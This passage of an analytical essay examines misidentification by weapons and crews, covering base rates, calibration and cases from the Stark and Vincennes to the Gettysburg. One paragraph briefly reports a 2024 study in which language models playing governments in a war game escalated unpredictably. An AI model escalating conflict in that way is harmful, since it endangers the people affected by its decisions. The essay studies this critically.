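In quiet waters, the stricter setting prevents about 90 false alarms but adds about 0.9 misses, so it is worth using unless a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. In the war, it prevents 72 false alarms but adds 180 misses, so it is worth using only if a false alarm is at least 2.5 times as bad as a miss. Using the earlier table's values for how bad each mistake is, a destroyer that might hit business jets should use the stricter setting in quiet waters and the looser one in the war. If the harmless contacts are airliners, it should use the stricter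 setting in both.

A better sensor helps the ship more than either setting does. Suppose a camera checks every contact that the looser setting flags, clears 90 per cent of the harmless ones and wrongly clears 1 per cent of the attackers. In quiet waters the ship then has about 10 false alarms, as with the stricter setting, but misses only 0.2 attackers instead of 1. This works only if the camera's errors have different causes from the radar's, and fog or darkness may remove the benefit.

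People often overlook the base rate when they judge a test. They hear that the detector flags 1 per cent of harmless contacts and assume that 1 per cent of its alarms are false, when the actual share here is 91 per cent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this effect in software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. In its example, a network produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from two real intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless entry in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, catching only 70 per cent of the intrusive entries would lower the share of real alarms from 66 to 58 per cent. So when attacks are rare, a designer gains much more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few attackers.

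Axelsson's main worry was that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. If a person has to approve each shot, frequent false alarms are dangerous because that person may dismiss a real missile as another mistake. Software that strikes back automatically would not learn to ignore alarms, but on Axelsson's figures, with two-thirds of alarms real, a third of its strikes would still target innocent users.

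### Small risks over many encounters

A weapon with a low error rate may still fire by mistake if it meets enough contacts. Suppose the chance of firing at a harmless contact is 1 in 10,000 per encounter. The chance of no mistakes in 10,000 independent encounters is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 63 per cent. That chance is under 10 per cent after 1,000 encounters and above 99 per cent after 50,000.

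The error rate would have to be about one in a million to keep the chance of any mistake in 10,000 encounters below 1 per cent, and it is unclear how anyone could prove a rate that low by testing. Misses accumulate in the same way. A gun that lets through one missile in a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one through if the enemy fires a hundred.

Real encounters are seldom independent. If an airline's daily flight matches a weapon's criteria, the weapon may misclassify it every day, and so may every ship with the same software. If the weapon classifies that flight correctly once, it will probably do so again, so a thousand days without a mistake on one route are weaker evidence of safety than a thousand different routes without one. A crew's errors are correlated too, but the people in a fleet's crews have different habits, and one of them may notice what the others missed.

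### When reported confidence is wrong

The cost rule requires the true value of *p*, but in practice software estimates it. The estimate is *calibrated* if contacts rated at 90 per cent turn out to be real threats about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a weapon fires at contacts rated at 90 per cent, but only 60 per cent of them are threats. Its owners expect 10 wrong engagements in every 100 and get 40. A 90 per cent threshold implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. If a miss counts as one unit of harm, firing at a hundred of these contacts does 360 units and holding fire does 60, so the rule produces a much worse result than switching the weapon off would.

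An honest-belief standard for machines would have roughly this weakness, because the closest thing a machine has to a sincere belief is the confidence its software reports. A machine version of the reasonable-belief standard would also require evidence that such reports had usually been right.

A gap of this size is common among people. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only about 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. They were worse at recognising false statements than true ones. Two minutes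 of training reduced their overconfidence significantly. These were quick survey answers about world affairs, not readings of a radar screen, but they are a reason not to assume that a human supervisor's confidence is a sound check on a machine's.

Recent language models vary a great deal in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how sure they were of each answer. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.81. Guessing among the four options and always claiming 25 per cent confidence would average 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same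 as the one human volunteer, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's newest models in the test. The Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, so it does not measure calibration alone.

The gap was much wider on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems that it gave at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 that were still open and clearly stated, its average forecast was 61.7 per cent, and it solved nine, or 10.3 per cent. This was a harsh test, because picking problems with high forecasts tends to select those whose forecasts are too high. But a firing threshold selects cases in the same way, since the weapon acts only when the estimate is high.

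Neither study tested a weapon, and a radar classifier computes probabilities quite differently from a language model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model's stated confidence is more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. The evidence is therefore most relevant to an officer who asks a language model whether a contact is hostile.

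Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor sensitivity. In the mathematics study, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or more, and only 5 of the other 70, so its scores still helped to rank the problems. If a weapon's scores rank contacts well, engineers can compare them with known outcomes in data kept out of training and work out how often a reported 90 per cent is correct. They may find that the weapon should fire only above a reported 99 per cent, or that no score is high enough to justify firing.

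The correction may fail when the weapon is used somewhere new. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single reliability figure, because a rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice. A classifier's probabilities can become wrong just because the proportion of contacts that are hostile changes. Suppose engineers train one on equal numbers of attackers and harmless contacts, and it correctly learns to report a 99 per cent probability of attack for a certain kind of radar track. Such tracks are 99 times as common among attackers as among harmless contacts. The true probability that one comes from an attacker is 96 per cent where one contact in five is hostile, but 9 per cent where one in a thousand is.

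Elkan gives a formula for this adjustment that doesn't require retraining, provided that attackers and harmless contacts each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. A crew could enter a local base rate when it switches the weapon on, much as Phalanx operators set the speed limits. But the crew would have to estimate that rate, probably during a crisis. If it entered one in five when the true rate was one in a thousand, the screen could show a 96 per cent probability of attack for a contact that was very likely harmless.

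## How often have people and machines fired at threats that were not there?

The crews of two American warships made opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate Stark did nothing to stop an attacking Iraqi jet, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a routine flight to Dubai, killing 290 people. Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships, so American crews had good reason to worry about any aircraft that flew towards them. Naval investigators questioned both crews and worked out what their equipment had detected.

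### The Stark

The US Navy (2018) released the Stark inquiry's findings of fact but blacked out its opinions. At about 20:15 on 17 May, the Stark's captain learned that an Iraqi jet was flying south over the Gulf. He told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defences in his absence, to watch it closely. Another American ship, the Coontz, kept reporting that the jet was flying the way Iraqi aircraft flew before attacking ships. Briefers had told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a real danger.

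The Stark's own radar picked up the jet at 21:01. Two minutes later, when the jet was 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer replied, "No, wait". The jet turned towards the ship at 21:05. Nobody noticed the turn until 21:07, about when the pilot launched the first of two Exocet missiles. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew at first took for another vessel. His warning of an incoming missile reached the bridge but not the tactical action officer. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

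The crew expected the jet to fly past and were preparing to record its details for a routine report. The ship's Phalanx gun stayed in standby throughout, and its operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50. The captain, however, said he had kept the gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Even automatic mode might not have been enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the ship never turned to a position from which the gun could fire.

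The rules of engagement allowed the Stark to defend itself, and stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports the conclusion of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, that the ship's weapons could have defended it without its taking the first hit. Even a licence to shoot only at missiles in flight would have covered both Exocets. The case is therefore a good argument for keeping an automatic gun switched on and working, but a weak one for letting crews fire on less evidence of hostile intent.

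The Iraqi pilot had also made a mistake. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that he believed his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. American tracking data placed the USS Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside that zone.

### The Vincennes

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules, which emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (US Department of Defense, 1988), lists the Stark among the reasons the Vincennes captain decided to fire.

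On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was in a gunfight with small Iranian boats when an Airbus took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force shared with airlines. The ship's radar detected the plane 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as his instructions required for an unidentified aircraft flying out over the water from that airfield.

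The first serious error was in identifying the aircraft by its transponder, a radio that answers identification queries with a code. The sailor identifying the aircraft saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. He had left his equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An officer later jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up.

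When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The captain had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. At about 10 miles he fired two missiles.

| | What the ship's recordings showed | What the crew reported |
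|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | A civilian code only | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, three or four miles from its centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

Because the testimony differed so much from the recordings, Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Several sailors sincerely remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that altitude only as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had initially told the public that the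 aircraft was diving outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted his account with Fogarty's findings.

Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. This is limited evidence in favour of machines, because the ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the aircraft accurately but could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Crowe noted that without the F-14 report the contact would still have been labelled "unidentified assumed hostile", and he expected the captain would have treated it the same way. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crist's view fits the captain's behaviour better, since the captain had held fire when the aircraft passed his own 20-mile limit because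 the ship had detected no fighter radar. If Crowe was right, better displays would not have saved the airliner, and the fault lay in a rule that presumed silent aircraft to be hostile.

The captain of the American frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, saw the same aircraft and judged it harmless. He took into account that it would not pass close to his ship, that it was emitting no fighter radar, and that F-14s were poor at attacking ships. His situation was easier, because nobody was shooting at the Sides and the aircraft was not heading for it. Still, his judgment makes it hard to claim that every competent officer would have fired.

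Crowe and the defence secretary decided not to discipline anyone. They ordered psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The large screens in front of the captain had been unable to show altitude.

A licence that covered only missiles in flight would have let the Stark fire at the Exocets and stopped the Vincennes from firing at the airliner. But it would also have required the Vincennes to let a real F-14 come close enough to attack, which by Fogarty's account meant within two miles for ordinary bombs.

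### The Patriot shootings of 2003

People aboard the Vincennes misread correct data from the computer. With the Patriot, an American land-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, the errors began with the computer. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. A British board of inquiry reconstructed the sequence in a report published the following year:

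1. The Patriot's computer compared the Tornado's flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad, because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had.
2. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its transponder had failed without warning the crew.
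3. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its operators could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft in the area.
4. The operators saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms.
5. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

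The board thought that if the operators had waited, the computer would probably have corrected its classification as the Tornado's path changed. The operators had followed their rules for self-defence. A person approved the shot, but the approval was a poor check because it relied almost entirely on the classification it was supposed to test.

The following night, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

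*Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes the second fatal shooting, on 2 April. A Patriot unit detected what looked like a ballistic missile, but the track was false, probably caused by interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without meaning to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it could engage once the launchers were ready. Two missiles flew towards the false track and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

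In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic, which might suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. With so many friendly flights, even a low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually.

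### Air-defence errors since 2020

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it left Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran but therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the contact, but his message did not get through, and he fired without permission. Canadian investigators found no evidence that the shooting was premeditated, but they held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that allowed it.

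The American cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when it fired at two F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. Its crew took the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

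The Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and that night they were launching drones and missiles at the carrier group. The Gettysburg's identification equipment and the data link that shared aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The sailors on duty did not know that the identification system was down and believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so an unanswered query looked like evidence of an enemy. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but for almost five minutes the officer responsible for the group's operations gave no order to cease fire.

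U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and crew members' failure to challenge one another as causes. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. But better training would not have fixed the identification system. A senior officer told reporters that the system's software fault affected other ships too, so it could have misled several crews in the same way on the same night.

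The Navy's investigators called the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", whereas Fogarty had called the Vincennes captain prudent. Both judgements resemble a reasonable-belief standard, but Fogarty considered what the Vincennes crew had told their captain. The Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to the captain, and thought he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew beforehand. Like the European Court in *McCann*, they examined the preparation as well as the decision to fire. This approach suits automated weapons better.

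Such mistakes have continued. In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near an Azerbaijan Airlines jet in December 2024. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, and 38 people died. Putin said the missiles had been meant for Ukrainian drones, so the air-defence crew may have identified its target correctly and still hit an airliner. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to US Central Command. All six crew members survived.

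### Mistakes on the ground

The same errors occur on the ground, where no radar classifies the target. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that every input indicated an approaching enemy and that he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

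His sources probably agreed partly because they were all expecting the same enemy, and several people repeating one mistaken belief can look like strong confirmation. Something similar happened aboard the Vincennes, where three other sailors supported the report that the airliner was descending. Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

Ramos concludes that a person should keep making lethal decisions in close combat, and that machines should only inform them. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. The 2009 case supports using such software better than it supports human control, since a person was in control and had plenty of help. Ramos is also too optimistic about autonomous weapons at sea and in the air. He describes these as uncluttered settings where telling targets apart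 is straightforward, but the Patriot and Gettysburg cases happened there.

Roughly half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, according to Larry Lewis, an analyst who led several Pentagon studies of such casualties. Most of the others were people near a target that the attackers had identified correctly. Lewis's estimate is a share of casualties, so it doesn't show how often soldiers were wrong when they judged somebody hostile.

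The share also depends on who investigates. Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of air strikes, mainly in Iraq and Syria, for The New York Times in 2021. The military cited misidentification in only 4 per cent of the cases where it accepted that it had harmed civilians. Reporters found that misidentification was a factor in 17 per cent of incidents at the sites they visited, and in nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there. They could not visit every site and may have ended up at the worst ones, but they spoke to survivors, whom the military had rarely interviewed.

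In laboratory studies, researchers can count every decision. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Joshua Correll and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known test, in which players see photographs of men, each holding either a gun or something harmless such as a phone, and must quickly press "shoot" or "don't shoot". When players had 630 milliseconds to respond, they shot roughly one unarmed man in seven and spared roughly one armed man in ten. They were more likely to shoot an unarmed man if he was Black, and more likely to spare an armed man if he was white. In a later study, police officers made fewer mistakes than civilians, and a man's race affected the officers' speed more than their decisions.

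The players were not in danger, and half the men on the screen were armed, a far higher share than on any street, so these error rates don't indicate how often police officers shoot unarmed people. They are better evidence that people make both kinds of error under time pressure, as the American soldiers in the virtual town did, and that irrelevant features of a target can shift people's threshold for firing.

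Most tests of AI models in military settings have not measured how often the models see threats that are not there. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the governments of imaginary countries in a war game, and all five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now out of date, and a game about national policy cannot show how often a model would mistake a spade for a rifle. A fair comparison would give models and trained people the same images and time limit, and count false alarms and misses separately for each group.

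### Arkhipov's refusal

Vasili Arkhipov, aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, is the best-known example of someone refusing to act on an apparent attack. When American depth charges fell on 27 October 1962, the crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days. Parts of the submarine had reached 45 degrees Celsius, and some of the exhausted men feared that a world war had already begun. Like the crew of the Vincennes, the crew of B-59 were under great stress and had a ready explanation for what they were hearing.

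According to Leys, Arkhipov reasoned that if there was no attack, firing a nuclear torpedo would not be justified as self-defence. Soviet procedure required his consent, so his refusal meant the torpedo could not be fired. The details come largely from sailors' memories recorded decades later, and the accounts disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

Arkhipov shows what a person can add. He doubted that the explosions around his submarine were an attack, which a program with a fixed list of hostile signs might never do. But one case cannot establish that people usually show such restraint. The tactical action officer on the Stark also chose to wait, though much less depended on his decision, and the jet turned out to be attacking. The outcome on B-59 also depended on a rule that let one dissenting officer prevent a launch. Such a rule is sensible when firing could start a nuclear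 war and there is time to argue, but it would be useless for a ship with a missile twelve seconds away.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires a count of all the harmless contacts that a crew or machine assessed, and armed forces seldom publish that count. Fogarty found that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre near the Gulf in a single week. Most of them never came near a warship, and nobody recorded how many the crews examined and correctly ignored.

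The Patriot's error rate can look low or high depending on how it is calculated. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine enemy missiles, so about 18 per cent of their eleven targets were friendly. Both figures are correct, but neither gives the chance that a Patriot would misclassify a friendly aircraft on its radar, because some aircraft passed several batteries and others passed none.

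The known cases are also unrepresentative. Investigators look into the loss of an airliner or an ally's jet, but rarely into a shot that missed or a contact that a crew nearly engaged. In June 1988 the American warship Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai and directed it to turn, which nearly caused a collision with another airliner. The incident is on record because air traffic controllers protested. Reports from the owners of automatic weapons are also hard to interpret. At the ICRC meeting in 2016, one speaker said that Iron Dome had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats, but gave no number. Another said that C-RAM had no reported incidents of civilian harm in 11 years. The C-RAM record is encouraging, but it would be more informative with a count of how often the system had fired and how often civilian aircraft had flown within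 its range.

These cases also do not allow a fair comparison of people with machines. In nearly every air-defence error, software supplied a track or label and a person interpreted it. The machines handled different targets from those that soldiers face in a village.

Finally, a destroyed target may never be correctly identified. The crew of the Vincennes reported 25 minutes after firing that they had shot down an F-14, and more than nine hours later they still called it an F-14. By then the American command knew that an Iranian airliner was overdue at Dubai. If the aircraft had been a smuggler's, with no flight plan and nobody waiting for it, the Navy might still count it as a fighter.

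## Should a machine with no one aboard be allowed to fire first?

The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg fired at harmless aircraft because they thought those aircraft were about to attack. The law makes allowances for people in that position, largely because they could be killed while waiting for certainty. That reason doesn't apply when a drone has no one aboard and nobody else is in danger, so the drone can wait for better evidence of an opponent's intentions instead of acting on a guess.

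Supporters of military robots see the absence of a crew as an advantage. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, claims that a machine could fight more ethically than soldiers do. An essay from Dakota Digital Academy defends this claim on the grounds that a robot, having no fear for itself, can hold its fire when in doubt, where a person might rightly have to shoot. But a robot waits only if its owners set it to wait. A Phalanx gun has no fear either, yet it fires at approaching targets to protect the sailors aboard its ship. A navy might also set its drones to defend themselves so as not to lose equipment it paid for.

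### Letting a swarm take the first hit

During a crisis, before war has broken out, Leys would require *swarms*, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, to wait until they have been attacked before shooting. They could fire earlier only when necessary to protect human life. Leys bases this rule on a point he quotes from Paul Scharre, that a swarm's fighting power declines gradually as it loses drones, whereas a force that relies on one sophisticated ship or aircraft can lose most of its power at once. The American military has tested a swarm of about a hundred small aircraft, called Perdix, released from a fighter jet.

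He imagines a swarm patrolling a disputed border. It detects an anti-aircraft missile's radar locking on to it, and calculates that the missile will destroy 5 to 10 per cent of its drones. The drones are allowed to evade the missile, but not to fire at it or its launch site until it has exploded. Nobody would expect a human pilot to wait that long. In a second example, the drones detect a child pointing what looks like a rocket launcher at them. A soldier would have to choose between killing a child and perhaps being killed, while the swarm risks only some of its drones.

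This rule is stricter than a licence to respond only to hostile acts, because a missile in flight is already a hostile act. It therefore seems to go a little too far, since shooting down a real missile hurts nobody, unlike a strike on the launch site. The best reason to hold fire even then is that the system may have misidentified the target. In 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile, and two men died. A swarm that waits for the explosion can't make that mistake, but it loses perhaps seven drones in a hundred. That loss may be acceptable if the drones are cheap and nobody is near them.

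Leys expects the rule to improve the evidence, since wreckage is better proof of an attack than a software prediction. The rule also prevents the swarm from responding to a predicted attack that never happens. These are real advantages, but an explosion proves less than he suggests. It doesn't show who fired, and in a tight formation a collision between two drones might look like a hit, so the swarm's software still has to infer whether it was attacked and by whom.

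Leys also thinks the rule would make a proportionate response easier, because the swarm could base it on the damage it has suffered rather than on a forecast. But elsewhere in the same article he argues that when an attack threatens only machines, and firing back would endanger people, proportionality may require the machine to hold its fire. Suppose the missile destroys seven drones and its launcher has a crew of three. The damage is now certain, but on Leys's own argument it may not justify killing the crew. Being hit first would then allow the swarm to shoot at the next missile or at an unattended launcher, but perhaps at little else.

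The last gain he claims is time for human control between the detection of an attack and its completion. That interval is usually short. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second from 20 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. The time after the attack is more valuable. Most of the swarm is still flying and nobody on its side is hurt, so a commander can take ten minutes to check the recordings or telephone the other government. The captain of a crewed ship who also waits may have dead sailors and a fire to deal with before he can think about a response.

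### Can damage to a machine justify killing?

Roff (2015) goes much further in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, arguing that a state may not fight even a clearly defensive war if it plans to use autonomous weapons. To isolate the problem, she imagines that State A unjustly threatens State D's territory or independence, and State D responds with machines and no troops.

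Roff thinks State D weakens its case for using force by sending machines, even though this defence seems ideal because its soldiers stay at home and the harm falls on the aggressor. In an ordinary war, a threat to the state also threatens the soldiers who defend it, and their right to protect their own lives supports the state's case. With no soldiers at risk, State D loses that support.

Roff then weighs the war's benefits against its harms, using a test from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. The test counts only benefits that belong to the just cause, such as stopping the invasion, but includes every foreseeable harm. Among the harms, she includes an arms race, the spread of autonomous weapons to other countries and a poorer chance of a negotiated peace. In Leys's summary of her reasoning, a state whose fighters cannot die has less reason to stop fighting.

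Roff also considers two autonomous aircraft shooting at each other far from any people. Only property is at risk in such a fight, and she notes that the common law does not allow lethal force to protect property. The Brineys lost their case over the spring gun for much the same reason.

Leys replies that Roff uses the philosophical version of proportionality, not the legal one. The legal test compares the force each side used and the resulting casualties and damage. It doesn't include the effects of an arms race, and states do not have to keep reapplying it throughout a war. This is a good answer to the claim that the law forbids State D's defence, but, as Leys accepts, it does not address Roff's moral argument.

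Leys's reply about property is weaker. He says the law of armed conflict differs fundamentally from domestic criminal law, for example because only the law of armed conflict permits killing by mistake. But English and American criminal courts also excuse some people who kill by mistake in self-defence. More importantly, Leys is writing about crises before a war, when the wartime permission to attack enemy soldiers does not yet apply, and he says himself that proportionality is generally stricter then.

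The main difficulty with Roff's example is that State D still has a population. If an invading army destroys the drones at the border and then marches on a city, the attack on the drones was the first stage of an attack on people. Her argument works better for a machine on patrol far from anyone. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, also find limits in objections of this kind, which depend on the idea that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent because they will be easier to start.

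It is also unclear whether destroying an uncrewed craft counts as an armed attack under the Charter. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* assumes that an attack on property can be one, without explaining why, according to Leys. The Eritrea-Ethiopia claims commission decided in 2005 that local border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even if people died. If that is right, shooting down one patrol drone can hardly qualify. But in *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough, and a government that lost a large uncrewed warship would probably rely on that passage.

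### Machines that are worth defending

Holding fire until attacked is easiest to justify for a swarm, because its owner can tolerate losing some of the machines. It is harder to justify for a navy with four large uncrewed ships, since a missile that sinks one destroys a quarter of them. The ship may also carry codes or sensors that the navy doesn't want an enemy to recover.

Under the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, the threshold for firing depends heavily on how much the navy values the machine. If the contact might be a business jet with four aboard, an uncrewed boat valued at one life should fire only when the chance that the contact is hostile is at least 80 per cent. For a bigger ship valued at ten lives, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. Few officials would want to explain to the families that they had accepted a 71 per cent chance of killing four people to save an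 empty ship. A navy can avoid this by refusing to risk lives beyond some limit to protect equipment, and a first-blow rule is a simple way to do so.

Uncrewed ships may also protect people elsewhere. One might sail 50 miles ahead of a troop convoy, carrying the radar the convoy depends on. If a missile hit that ship, nobody would die in the strike, but the convoy would be unable to detect the next missile. Whether Leys's exception for human life covers this case depends on how directly an attack has to threaten people. His own example is a very direct threat, an artillery battery preparing to fire on a populated area.

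If protecting people indirectly is enough to qualify for the exception, nearly every military machine qualifies, because almost all military equipment helps protect someone. If it isn't enough, the uncrewed radar ship can't fire at an incoming missile it could have shot down, and the convoy may lose its radar. A reasonable compromise would let the ship shoot at the missile but require a person to decide whether to strike whoever launched it.

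An adversary who knows the rule can also exploit it. Suppose one missile destroys seven drones in a swarm of a hundred. The attacker could fire fifteen missiles at once and leave no drones to shoot back. Or it could fire one a week from a truck that drives away each time. If every missile counts as a new first blow, the swarm will last about fifteen weeks and the attacker will lose only missiles. A designer could reduce both dangers by applying the rule only when the expected loss is small, and by suspending it for a month after any attack. However, the first change makes the swarm depend on a forecast again, which is what Leys wanted to avoid.

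Leys concedes a similar weakness in two related safeguards for machines that have lost contact with their commanders. The safeguards might make a state's weapons less aggressive than it would like, which would benefit an opponent. He accepts this because failing to fire doesn't break the law and tends to calm a crisis, while firing wrongly may break the law and fail to calm the crisis. His argument is persuasive for an isolated incident, but less so if the opponent has noticed this restraint and plans around it.

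### The underwater drone that China took

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The drone was one of two ocean gliders that an American government ship, the Bowditch, was recovering. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful and demanded the glider back. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (Schmitt and Goddard, 2017) cites press reports that China agreed within two days to return it and had done so by 20 December.

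Nobody fired, and a glider probably could not have defended itself without making matters worse. To resist capture, it would have had to attack Chinese sailors who were threatening nobody's life. Leys's rule would have barred it from firing because nothing had exploded. The American rules of engagement are less clear. They count force used directly to obstruct a mission as a hostile act, so a commander might have argued that the seizure qualified, but they also allow no more force than necessary.

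The affair is good evidence that a government can recover a stolen machine without shooting, but waiting can still do harm, because five days is enough time to copy data or examine a design. Iran also seized two uncrewed American surface vessels in 2022 and later released them. If seizures have no consequences, other navies may try them too. But an owner can respond without lethal force by programming the craft to erase its memory, sound an alarm, dive or sink itself when somebody tries to lift it out of the water. None of these responses requires the software to decide whether the people alongside are thieves, rescuers or fishermen who netted the craft by accident.

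### Warship, weapon or government property?

The Pentagon described the glider as a "sovereign immune vessel". *Sovereign immunity* protects a state's property from the jurisdiction of other states, so foreign officials may not arrest, search or inspect a government ship. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) argues that China had no right to take the glider, whatever its legal category, because it belonged to the American government.

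Immunity makes a seizure unlawful, but it doesn't determine how much force the owner may use to prevent one. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, say that officers keep the right to protect property aboard such vessels, and that remote operators arguably have it too. Protecting property can mean steering away or sending a warning. A right to kill would go much further, and immunity alone does not establish one.

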